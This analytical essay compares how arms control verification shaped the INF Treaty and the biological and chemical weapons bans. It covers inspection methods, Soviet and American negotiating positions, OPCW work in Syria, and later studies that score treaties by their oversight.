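In March 1987 the United States proposed short-notice inspections of declared missile sites and of any other place where missiles might be hidden. In April Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the secretary of state, more thorough verification than the United States was prepared for. Yuli Vorontsov, a senior Soviet diplomat, pointed out that the American plan would send inspectors only to the gates of missile factories, while Moscow proposed to let them inside.

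The American negotiators doubted that Moscow was sincere. Maynard Glitman, who led them, says in an interview published by ADST (2016), an oral history archive for American diplomats, that the Soviet side was trying to score propaganda points. He also says that each time American officials closed one loophole they thought of another, and their proposals grew until Soviet inspectors could have demanded to see a factory that made Froot Loops, a breakfast cereal. A White House official called this the "Fruit Loops problem".

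On 25 August the United States greatly reduced its demands for inspection. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the new plan would prevent cheating without helping Soviet spies (*U.S. Trims Verification Plan for Missile Treaty*). Time magazine called the change extraordinary for Reagan, who had attacked SALT II for its weak verification.

| What inspectors could see | American plan, March 1987 | Treaty, December 1987 |
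|---|---|---|
| Destruction of missiles | Yes | Yes |
| Declared bases and support sites | At short notice | At short notice |
| Missile factories | Permanent monitoring of declared sites | Permanent monitoring of one site on each side |
| Any other suspicious site | At short notice | No |

The official explanation was that Gorbachev's acceptance of a complete ban in July had made the wider inspections less necessary. This was partly true, but American officials also worried about their own secrets. Soviet inspectors might have learned about stealth aircraft, advanced radar or industrial processes, and some of the sites belonged to private companies. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspection altogether. American newspapers were already discussing the danger of spying in March, before Gorbachev accepted the ban. In 1988 William Burns, by then the head of ACDA, told Congress that inspections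 anywhere and at any time would put American security at unnecessary risk.

Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have accepted itself, because it expected Moscow to refuse. The March 1987 plan was less clearly a bluff of this kind, since Gorbachev had accepted inspection in principle five months earlier. More likely, officials who had demanded strict verification for years had never had to think hard about hosting Soviet inspectors.

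### Why a ban was easier to check than a limit

Under the Reykjavik terms, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 SS-20s with three warheads each. An American inspector who saw an SS-20 would have had to work out whether it was one of the permitted 33. Under a complete ban, any SS-20 was a violation once the period for destroying the missiles was over.

A limit would also have required both countries to keep some factories and test ranges running, because missiles wear out and crews have to practise. ACDA explains that the two sides could ban production and flight tests only after agreeing to keep no missiles. Without production or tests, a hidden force would become less reliable each year. Glitman says experts expected the banned missiles to be obsolete after about 13 years, so the negotiators allowed 13 years of inspections.

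The ban covered missiles and launchers but not the nuclear devices inside the warheads. Each side could remove these devices and the guidance equipment before destroying a missile. The United States supported this partly because the destruction of nuclear devices would have been very hard to verify.

Complete bans are not always easier to enforce. Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that one secret bomb matters more when a country is supposed to have none. But the INF Treaty left both countries with thousands of warheads on longer-range missiles, so a few hidden SS-20s would have barely changed the military balance.

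### How the inspections worked

The two governments first exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles and launchers, with technical details, photographs and site diagrams. The Soviet side handed over its data in four parts, the last of them six days before the signing. The Senate approved the treaty by 93 votes to 5, and it took effect on 1 June 1988 (The Foreign Service Journal, 2012). Inspectors then had 90 days to visit the listed sites and check the figures.

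After that, inspectors made three other kinds of visit. They watched missiles being destroyed, confirmed that closed sites had closed, and made short-notice visits to sites on the list, naming the site only a few hours before they arrived. Soviet negotiators at first objected that the hosts needed more time to prepare. They also wanted inspectors to count only the missiles they were shown, but eventually agreed to let them look inside any structure or container large enough to hold a banned missile, stage or launcher.

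The two sides argued about container sizes until the last days of the talks. Soviet negotiators wanted to open any box that could hold the smallest stage of a Pershing, but would not let the Americans open boxes that could hold only the smallest stage of an SS-20. Glitman walked out of a meeting over this, and the Soviet negotiator followed him out and conceded.

Both countries destroyed ballistic missiles mainly by blowing them up or by burning their fuel while the missiles were fixed in place, and then crushing what was left. They cut up cruise missiles. The Soviet Union was also allowed to destroy up to 100 of its longer-range missiles by launching them, but it was not allowed to use the flights to collect engineering data that might have helped it maintain a secret force.

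The most difficult site was the factory at Votkinsk, which had assembled the SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25. After Gorbachev accepted a complete ban, the Americans thought they no longer needed to monitor factories permanently. But in October 1987 the Soviets said the first stages of the two missiles looked so alike that an inspector could not easily tell them apart. Workers might therefore assemble an SS-20 and ship it as an SS-25. The Moscow Times (2012) describes the American worry that an SS-20 might leave the factory hidden inside the slightly larger SS-25.

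The Soviet negotiators themselves proposed that Americans monitor the gates of the Votkinsk plant. In return, Soviet inspectors monitored a plant at Magna, Utah, that had made Pershing II stages. Each side could station 30 inspectors at the other's plant and open eight canisters a year to measure the missile stages inside. If a plant shipped 80 canisters in a year and eight held banned missiles, inspectors who opened eight at random would have a 59 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only one canister held a banned missile, their chance would fall to 10 per cent.

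The treaty therefore also allowed inspectors to image every missile canister that left the plant. The American device, CargoScan, used X-rays to measure the second stage, which differed in size between the two missiles, without revealing other details of the SS-25. Glitman recalls that when he suggested an X-ray machine, a scientist replied that one strong enough would "cook everything between Votkinsk and the Urals". The negotiators wrote the machine into the treaty anyway, and engineers built it afterwards. Soviet officials later complained that its images covered several centimetres more of the missile than the two sides had agreed.

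The system still used satellites. The United States could ask the Soviet Union up to six times a year to open the garage roofs at an SS-25 base and bring the missiles out, and then use satellites to check for SS-20s among them.

American and Soviet teams made more than 230 inspections in the first year, according to the encyclopedia article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Both sides had three years to destroy all the missiles the treaty banned. The Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s in May 1991, as Harahan (1993) records in *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*.

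| Missiles destroyed | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Range of 1,000 to 5,500 km | 889 | 677 |
| Range of 500 to 1,000 km | 957 | 169 |
| Total | 1,846 | 846 |

The Soviet total includes 239 SS-23s, new missiles that Moscow said could fly only 400 km and so fell outside the treaty's range limits. Gorbachev gave them up because the United States insisted, and his generals criticised him for it.

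### Better procedures or a change of policy?

The INF Treaty is Coe and Vaynman's main example of an open deal. Their theory predicts such deals when satellites cannot detect enough but inspectors can do little harm. They argue that between the first and second rounds of talks, both governments came to see inspection as safer. The Americans dropped their most intrusive demands and designed a sensor that protected Soviet secrets, while the Soviet leaders concluded that they had exaggerated the danger.

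The theory describes the American side well. The United States had wanted inspectors inside the Soviet Union for decades, but it reduced its demands when it realised what Soviet inspectors might see in return. In the last weeks of the talks, American negotiators still wanted to exclude some of their own sites from inspection. In his memoir, Glitman describes a trade-off between certainty about Soviet behaviour and the safety of American secrets, in much the same terms as the theory.

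Technology explains the Soviet acceptance of on-site inspection less well, because the new equipment came too late. Gorbachev accepted inspection in principle in October 1986 and offered a very intrusive version in April 1987. The need for a sensor at Votkinsk arose only in October 1987, and the sensor did not exist when he signed the treaty. American research on monitoring factory gates had begun earlier, after the Defense Department asked Sandia National Laboratories for ideas in late 1983. This research probably made the Votkinsk arrangement easier to negotiate. But if engineers had failed to build the sensor, the two sides could have opened more canisters, though this would have exposed somewhat more secret Soviet information.

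The best evidence of why Moscow changed its policy comes from a Politburo meeting in August 1986, although the meeting concerned inspections of conventional forces in Europe and so bears only indirectly on missiles. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the general staff, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the Soviet divisions were, and "see all that shame". One of Gorbachev's advisers replied that Soviet inspectors would learn useful things about American forces. The politicians overruled Akhromeev. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, wrote in his memoirs that resistance to inspection had been mainly an effort "to hide our weaknesses and inadequacies". Inspections could also help Gorbachev by giving him more control over his own military.

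Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that inspections threatened the generals' reputations but not Soviet security. Yet they treat a very similar fear as proof that inspection was dangerous in the case of Britain, where the Admiralty worried in 1932 that inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. Knowing that Soviet divisions were disorganised would surely help an enemy as much as knowing that British stocks were low. The main difference is that the British government accepted its military's objection and the Soviet government overruled it. If we infer how dangerous inspection was from what leaders decided, the theory will fit every case. According to a history by Alexander Savelev and Nikolay Detinov that Coe and Vaynman cite, agencies in Moscow did study the question again and decided that earlier fears were exaggerated. But that doesn't explain why the government was willing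 to reconsider in 1986 after refusing for so long.

Gorbachev had several reasons to want the treaty. Soviet leaders saw the Pershing II as a particularly dangerous weapon, and the Soviet military supported the treaty partly to get rid of it. The American deployments therefore mattered because they gave the United States missiles in Europe that it could offer to give up in 1987, which it had not had in 1981. The economy probably mattered too. The National Security Archive says Soviet leaders had recognised that the economic system they inherited from Stalin had failed, and at Politburo meetings Gorbachev linked the treaty to the wider improvement of relations with the United States. These motives explain why he wanted an agreement better than they explain any particular inspection rule, but wanting one so badly gave him much less reason to protect his generals from embarrassment.

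Verification may not have been the main obstacle, even though the last arguments were about it. *Milestones*, an official American history, describes NATO's approval of the Soviet proposal that summer as the last major obstacle. According to Glitman, the last arguments were about verification because little else remained by then, and issues that nobody would have thought so important three months earlier suddenly seemed vital.

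Reagan and the Senate would probably not have accepted the treaty without inspectors, so verification was necessary. But inspectors could have counted trucks and measured missiles in 1983 if Moscow had let them in. The treaty became possible in the second round of talks mostly because the Soviet government agreed to equal limits and then to inspection.

### After the inspectors left

The inspections ended in 2001 after 13 years, although the ban had no end date. That was long enough to cover the SS-20 and the Pershing II, which would have been obsolete by then, but it left no inspections to check whether either country was later developing a new missile of the same range.

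From 2014 the United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile could fly more than 500 km and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. In October 2018 the United States announced it would withdraw, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

More inspections might not have settled the dispute over Russia's 9M729 missile. Inspectors could visit only the sites listed under the treaty, because the United States had given up its demand to see suspicious sites elsewhere. Even with access to a 9M729, an inspector could not have measured its range. Flight-test data would have been more useful, but Russia would have had to share them.

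Mayhew and colleagues blame the treaty's collapse partly on the two governments' failure to make full use of its commission for compliance disputes. They argue that such disputes harden once they become public, and recommend raising them early and in private. One of them, Nikolai Sokov, took part in the INF negotiations for the Soviet Union. Their advice is sensible for misunderstandings and violations a government is willing to correct, but it would not have helped much if Russia had decided it wanted the missile more than the treaty.

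The American experience casts doubt on the idea that detection deters cheating. The United States said it had detected a violation, but its accusations did not make Russia give up the missile. The United States had destroyed its own missiles of this range by 1991, so unlike in the 1980s, it had nothing comparable to deploy quickly or offer in exchange. It could leave the treaty, but that would also release Russia from the ban.

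## Biological and chemical weapons: one ban without verification, one with it

INF Treaty inspectors looked for missiles, which have no civilian use. Bans on biological and chemical weapons are harder to verify because ordinary industrial plants can make the weapons. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a nerve agent factory needs much of the same equipment as a pesticide factory. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 provides for inspections of military sites and private factories around the world. If monitoring decides what governments can agree on, the two kinds of weapon should differ enough technically to explain why only one ban has inspectors.

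### Telling weapons from industry

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that two features of a technology affect how easily governments can limit its military use. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. A battleship looks nothing like a cargo ship, but many military drones look just like civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's military, whereas inspectors at a drone factory might learn about many other weapons and products.

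Governments need closer monitoring when a technology's military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but close monitoring gives away more secrets when the technology is widely used. The worst case is when both conditions hold, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", because governments then need inspectors but would give away too many secrets by letting them in.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
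|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Agreement possible with little or no inspection (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreement possible with intrusive inspection (nuclear material, chemical weapons) | Dead zone (cyber weapons, drones, biotechnology) |

A test of the theory on 24 technologies found strong support for it. One result bears on the missile freeze that the United States proposed in 1964. Soviet space rockets then used the same boosters and launch sites as Soviet missiles, so the Americans wanted to inspect both. By 1971 the space rockets had grown larger and the missiles had moved into silos, and American analysts could easily tell them apart. On this account, verification became easier because the rockets changed, whether or not the satellites improved. But Moscow also refused the freeze because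 it would have locked in an American lead.

### A treaty without inspectors

Until the late 1960s, diplomats usually discussed biological and chemical weapons together. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned their use in war but let countries make and store them. In 1968 Britain suggested dealing with biological weapons first, because a chemical ban would need verification and armies were much less willing to give up their chemical weapons.

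In November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of the American stockpile. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use because they act slowly and unpredictably, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for biological and chemical weapons, but it dropped this demand in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

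Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Nicholas Sims, who found that the negotiators deliberately left out verification because it would have required inspections that Moscow found unacceptable. The United States accepted the omission because it saw little reason for anyone to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's model shows why that belief mattered. In the earlier example, a round of secret work cost 0.1 and had a one-in-ten chance of success, with a gain of 6 if it succeeded. If the gain were only 1, the expected benefit would be 0.95 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.095, which is less than the cost, so a government would not cheat even if nobody was watching. The US government saw biological weapons in roughly this way in 1972. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assumption, since a state that doesn't want a weapon needs no deal to stop it from building one.

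Around the time it signed the treaty, the Soviet government decided to expand its biological weapons programme. It soon set up an organisation called Biopreparat to run much of the work under cover of civilian research and drug manufacture. Estimates of the programme's peak staff reach about 60,000. Its scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox, and it had factories that could produce anthrax by the tonne in wartime. Some Soviet officials seem to have believed that the American biodefence programme also hid weapons work, which gave them another reason to continue.

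Foreign intelligence agencies learned little about the Soviet biological weapons programme for years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons site, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outsiders could not prove otherwise. Satellites could photograph the buildings but not show what was growing inside. The scale of the programme became clear only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. British and American experts visited four of its sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the programme was making weapons, although their hosts denied it. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

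Vaynman and Volpe suggest that no treaty might have been better than one with such compliance problems. That seems too harsh. The United States had already given up its own weapons, so it would have gained little by refusing to sign, and the Soviet Union would probably have built the programme anyway.

### Why the protocol talks failed

In 1995 members of the convention began negotiating a protocol to add verification. The 2001 draft would have required countries to declare certain laboratories and factories, and would have allowed visits to check the declarations and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft and said no redrafting could save it. It raised three kinds of objections.

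The United States argued that the protocol would not catch cheats. A bacterium that divides every half hour can in theory have a million descendants in ten hours, so a country can keep a tiny sample and grow a stockpile when it wants one. It can also clean its equipment before inspectors arrive. Legitimate research can produce dangerous results too. *Dual-Use Threats* (Harris, 2019) describes Australian researchers who unexpectedly made a lethal mousepox virus while looking for a way to control mice with contraceptives.

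These doubts were reasonable, but large programmes are harder to hide. UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents. The inspectors had much stronger powers than the protocol would have provided.

Inspectors of biodefence programmes might learn which diseases a country's vaccines and detectors could not handle, and might mistake defensive work for a weapons programme. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American officials had secretly built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment, to see how easily someone else could do it. The factory made only harmless bacteria, but it would have been hard to explain to a foreign inspector.

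Biotechnology companies feared that inspectors would expose unpublished research and production methods. A sample could be especially damaging because a competitor might be able to grow the company's microbe from it. According to Vaynman and Volpe, the industry opposed inspections much more strongly than chemical companies had.

The United States therefore objected that the protocol was both too weak and too intrusive. Both objections could be true, but stronger inspections would have made the protocol more intrusive. Better technology might have helped with both problems if it had let inspectors detect weapons work without learning anything else.

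However, European governments with large drug industries of their own were willing to accept the draft. They faced the same technical problems but judged the risks differently, which suggests that politics mattered too. The draft also faced obstacles besides US opposition, since other countries still disagreed about export controls and definitions.

### The chemical talks

Chemical weapons were more important militarily. The Soviet Union had about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States nearly 30,000. Multilateral negotiations on a ban began in 1980, and Western governments insisted on compulsory inspections.

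In April 1984 Vice-President George H. W. Bush went to Geneva to present an American draft of a treaty banning chemical weapons. It would have required governments to open any military or government-owned site to inspectors within 24 hours of a demand. Soviet negotiators objected that this would cover nearly all Soviet factories, because the state owned them, but exempt private American ones.

Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the United States could accept its own proposal, which would have exposed secret sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons. Those who wanted the strictest terms won, and critics suspected that some of them were counting on the Soviet Union to refuse.

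In August 1987 the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections with no right of refusal, as part of Gorbachev's wider change of policy. Negotiators then had to work out how to check thousands of chemical plants without exposing commercial and military secrets. From 1988 governments held trial inspections at their own factories, and Britain also practised challenge inspections at sensitive military sites.

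These trials helped develop managed access, under which inspectors check for chemical weapons while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host can cover equipment, lock away documents and switch off computers. This eases the trade-off between transparency and security. Chemical companies helped design the procedures. Many of these companies were already used to government safety inspections, and their mature processes held fewer valuable secrets than those of biotechnology firms.

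The United States still retreated from its 1984 position. In July 1991 it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in proposing that the inspected country have much more control over access. Other governments thought this too weak, and the final treaty was a compromise.

Two months earlier, Bush, by then president, had removed a different obstacle by giving up two American demands. The United States had wanted to keep 2 per cent of its stockpile until every country with chemical weapons joined the treaty, and to reserve the right to retaliate with them. Negotiators finished the text in 1992, and 130 countries signed it in Paris in January 1993.

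### How chemical inspection works

Each member must declare its chemical weapons, the factories that made them and much of its civilian chemical industry. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declarations. For industry, the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, and adds a category for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals. The inspection figures come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

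| Category | Typical chemicals | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Weapons agents with few peaceful uses, such as sarin | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Chemicals with some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, an ink solvent that can be turned into mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in large quantities, such as phosgene, which goes into plastics | 10 |
| Other plants | Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

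Several thousand plants fall into the last category, so at this rate the average plant would go decades without an inspection. Routine inspections can deter a company or government from using a declared plant for weapons, but they are unlikely to find a secret plant.

During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's equipment and records with its declaration and can take samples. The main instrument for analysing these is a gas chromatograph–mass spectrometer. It separates a mixture by sending it through a long, narrow tube, which some chemicals pass through faster than others. It then breaks the molecules into charged fragments and measures their masses, producing a pattern that identifies the chemical. Inspectors can set the software to report only chemicals relevant to the treaty, which protects the company's other secrets.

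Any member can demand a challenge inspection if it suspects a violation elsewhere. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives, and may then take up to 108 hours to let the inspectors into the site. A government could therefore have five days to remove evidence, although inspectors can watch the exits for part of that time and may still find traces.

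Little of this needed a new invention. Laboratories had used the main analytical method for decades, though engineers had to make the instruments portable, and chemists had to build libraries of weapons agents and agree on standard tests. A Finnish research project began this work in the early 1970s, long before governments were ready to sign. Deciding what inspectors could see was a harder problem, which negotiators solved mostly with rules, covers and locked cabinets.

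### Does the technology explain the difference?

Vaynman and Volpe's two variables do not explain on their own why only the chemical weapons ban has verification, because biological and chemical technology get the same scores. Both are hard to distinguish from civilian industry, widely used in the economy and, as weapons, confined to specialised military units. Vaynman and Volpe add that commercial secrecy mattered more in biology. This is plausible, but they judge how much secrecy mattered partly from the debates whose results they are trying to explain.

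The paper's dates are also a problem. It treats biotechnology as widely used from 1953, when scientists discovered the structure of DNA, but it also says that commercial genetic engineering took off only after 1973. The diplomats who negotiated the 1972 biological convention faced a much smaller industry. If we count biotechnology as having few uses at that time, the theory predicts a treaty with intrusive inspections, but the actual treaty had none.

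A finer measure of distinguishability would help the theory, because chemical and biological weapons both score "low" even though a chemical ban is easier to verify. Sarin has almost no peaceful use, so finding it in a factory is strong evidence of a violation. Finding anthrax is much weaker evidence, because it occurs naturally and vaccine researchers need it. An army also needs tonnes of a chemical agent, which it must store and load into munitions, while a biological stockpile can begin with a single vial.

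Political will explains the timing of the treaties better than verification technology does. Nixon gave up biological weapons before there was a treaty, and chemical weapons plants were no easier to tell from civilian ones in 1993 than in 1980. Between those years, however, Moscow accepted inspectors and Washington gave up its demand to keep some weapons. The technical differences matter most for the failed protocol, since even a willing American government would have had good reason to doubt that inspectors could find a small secret programme.

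### What the inspectors have found

Members finished destroying all declared chemical stockpiles in 2023, according to OPCW (2024). Ouvry (2026), a maker of protective equipment, puts the total at more than 72,000 tonnes. Some older weapons remain. By January 2026, Japan had destroyed about 86 per cent of the declared munitions it had abandoned in China.

Undeclared weapons have been a bigger problem. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed in secret. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Members did not add Novichoks to the treaty's schedules until 2019, although the treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon.

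In February 2026, five European governments said that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. An assassin needs only a tiny amount of such a substance, so inspectors looking for militarily significant stockpiles have little chance of finding it.

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested one after the 2018 chemical attack in Douma, Syria, instead of launching air strikes. Governments may fear that an inspection that found nothing would clear a guilty country. The OPCW cannot start a challenge inspection itself. Its director-general similarly said that the organisation had no authority to act on its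 own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

Syria is the best test of what inspectors can do when a government deceives them. It joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people. The Hindustan Times article *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons* attributes Syria's decision to join to Russian and American pressure and the threat of air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped destroy.

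Inspectors soon noticed gaps in the declaration, and from 2014 the OPCW repeatedly said it could not confirm that the declaration was complete. In 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for sarin attacks in 2017. As al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out, the government must have either hidden some sarin or made more. The inspectors had detected a problem, but they could not find the weapons or make President Bashar al-Assad hand them over. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

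After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government opened sites and handed over documents. In May 2026 inspectors found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria, including type used in notorious Ghouta massacre* (2026). Syria then added a production facility, two storage facilities and the munitions to its declaration, as Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* reports. It regained its rights in July, and in August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. The inspectors made this progress because the new government wanted them to succeed, not because their instruments had improved.

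Even so, 19 of the 26 problems that inspectors had identified in Syria's declarations were still open in March 2026, and more than 100 sites might have been involved in the programme. Inspectors went to a base near Aleppo that January to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that someone had removed them a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard. In early November a team found equipment that had probably been used to make or deliver chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026).

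## What the cases show when they are compared

No single case can show whether verification technology decided if governments made agreements, but some patterns recur from the 1922 limits on battleships to the 1993 ban on chemical weapons. The second column of the table shows when governments could have checked the limits, whether or not they had agreed to them.

| Case | Good enough monitoring | Agreement | Political change beforehand | Left out | Main obstacle |
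|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Battleships** | Before 1914 | 1922, 1930 | Britain weakened by war; a settlement in the Pacific | Armies, aircraft and, until 1930, total cruiser tonnage | Politics for ships, both for armies |
| **Limited test ban** | By 1961 for the air, less certain for space | 1963 | Cuban crisis; Soviet quarrel with China | Underground tests | Politics |
| **150-kiloton test limit** | Mid-1970s, if the two sides had calibrated their sites | 1974, ratified 1990 | Détente, then the end of the Cold War | Smaller tests | Politics |
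| **Full test ban** | Late 1960s, by Washington's 1963 standard | 1996, not in force | Soviet collapse | A definition of "explosion" | Both in 1963, mostly politics later |
| **Missile launchers and defences** | Between about 1965 and 1968 | 1972 | Soviet Union caught up; Congress doubted missile defence | Bombers, stored missiles, warhead numbers | Probably both in 1964, politics after 1968 |
| **Multiple warheads** | Throughout the SALT I talks, for flight tests | None in time | None | Everything | Politics for a test ban |
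| **Intermediate-range missiles** | Before 1983, given access | 1987 | Gorbachev came to power | Missiles at sea and on aircraft | Politics |
| **Biological weapons** | Never | 1972 | Nixon gave up the weapons | Verification | Politics until 1971, both for the 2001 protocol |
| **Chemical weapons** | Laboratory methods by the 1970s, access rules after 1988 | 1993 | Moscow accepted inspectors; Washington gave up its reserve stockpile | No type of chemical weapon | Politics, then the terms of access |

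The last column is the least certain, because it depends on what governments would have done in circumstances that never arose. "Both" means that removing either obstacle alone would probably have changed nothing. The chemical talks after May 1991 are the case where verification came closest to being the only obstacle. The main governments wanted a ban by then, and much of the remaining argument was about how much inspectors could see.

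### What agreements covered

Monitoring affected what agreements covered more than whether governments made them. Negotiators left out underground tests in 1963 and stored missiles in 1972 because nobody could check them well enough, but governments still signed the agreements. Monitoring alone did not decide the scope either, since negotiators also left out cruisers in 1922 and bombers in 1972, which were easy to count.

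SALT I is the strongest counterexample, because without satellites negotiators would have had to drop almost every limit as impossible to verify. When no limit can be verified, monitoring does decide whether there is an agreement. The pattern therefore holds only if governments can already verify at least one limit worth having.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a different kind of exception, because it bans a whole class of weapons that nobody could monitor. But the United States had already given up these weapons, which governments rarely do with weapons they are competing to build.

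### When agreement came

Political change usually determined when governments reached an agreement. They could have checked limits on battleships and intermediate-range missiles years before they agreed to them. The chemical weapons talks fit this pattern less well, since they took another five years after the Soviet Union accepted challenge inspections in 1987. Part of that delay was political, but governments also needed time to test inspection procedures in real factories.

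A change in only one capital was often not enough. Gorbachev stopped nuclear testing in 1985, and Reagan carried on.

Political relations can also change without countries becoming friends. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, the former American defence official Trachtenberg (2025) cites the strategist Colin Gray's saying that arms control works best when it is needed least. On this view, countries that share goals can agree but have no reason to, and the rivalry that would give them a reason also prevents agreement. Trachtenberg concludes that meaningful agreements with Russia and China are impossible as long as both want to overturn the existing world order.

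The INF Treaty is hard to reconcile with this view. Egel and Vaynman point out that the two governments negotiated it while relations were tense. The governments then destroyed 2,692 missiles. Rivals can also share a narrow interest. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance that might have led to war between them. Russia did later violate the INF Treaty, as Trachtenberg could reply, but by then the Soviet missiles it banned had been gone for more than twenty years.

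### Safer access

Satellites made a large difference to SALT I, but for the INF Treaty and the chemical weapons ban, negotiators mainly needed ways to let inspectors in without exposing other secrets. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk and the covers and locked cabinets of managed access served this purpose. The 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme instead limited where inspectors went. They closely monitored reactors and centrifuge plants but not the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman defend leaving out the bases, arguing that visits could have helped the United States choose targets and that Iran might have refused a deal that included them.

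Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections before anyone had designed the Votkinsk machine, and this is the main evidence against giving safe access too much credit. Safer procedures helped willing governments finish a treaty, but there is little sign that they persuaded unwilling ones. They also did not keep the United States in the Iran agreement, which it left in 2018 even though Iran was complying, according to Perkovich's *No Losers*.

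### Demands that expected a refusal

Governments sometimes made proposals that they expected the other side to reject. American officials predicted in 1970 that Moscow would refuse to let inspectors examine its warheads, and critics suspected that Washington also expected its 1984 chemical weapons draft to be rejected. Perkovich explains that such proposals can be useful at home because an administration that wants money for new weapons may have to show Congress that it is also trying to limit them. He gives this as one reason why Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, persuaded Reagan to propose the zero option in 1981. He adds that recent administrations have invited China to talks on terms they knew it would reject.

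The test ban talks suggest that the United States wanted an agreement, because it kept lowering the number of inspections it asked for and would have had no reason to do so if it wanted a refusal. Even an insincere proposal can become a treaty, as the zero option did when Gorbachev accepted it. An official who doubts the other side's sincerity can therefore test it by accepting the proposal.

### Evidence from larger samples

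Nine rows are too few to support a general rule, and the same two governments dominate most of them. In April 2026 about 60 arms control specialists and students spent two days analysing a larger collection of treaties at the Alva Myrdal Centre, a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 into four levels of oversight:

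- Verified compliance, where an independent body has access and can confirm what states report.
- Demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks.
- Consultation, where states can raise concerns but have no binding way to resolve them.
- No oversight.

Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements had no oversight, making these the largest of the four groups. Governments signed 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The study concludes that verification depends on a political condition, which it describes as mutual trust at a time when both sides are highly vulnerable.

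The large share of agreements without oversight is evidence against the idea that governments sign only what they can check, but it is weaker than it seems, because a treaty can omit oversight and still be easy to monitor, as the naval treaties were. The study's heading also puts the share of regulated weapons without oversight at 40 per cent, although the study counted agreements, and one agreement may cover thousands of weapons while another covers a few islands. The study's categories are loose too. It lists SALT among the achievements of independent inspection, but SALT I had no inspectors, and the INF Treaty's inspectors worked for the two parties.

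The drop after the 1990s is more informative, because satellites and other sensors kept improving. But a count of new treaties leaves out older ones that were still working. START I inspections continued until 2009 and helped the United States and Russia check the reductions they had agreed in 2002. The figure of zero is also doubtful, since a 2006 treaty required five Central Asian countries to accept international nuclear inspections.

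A second team looked at 31 agreements in more detail. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored each from 0 to 100 using six features:

- How many verification mechanisms it had.
- How much inspectors could see.
- Whether inspectors were independent of the parties.
- Whether inspections were automatic.
- Whether it protected national technical means.
- How many stages of a weapon's life it covered.

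The team gave extra weight to the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, automatic inspections and the stages covered.

| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear agreement | 48.82 |
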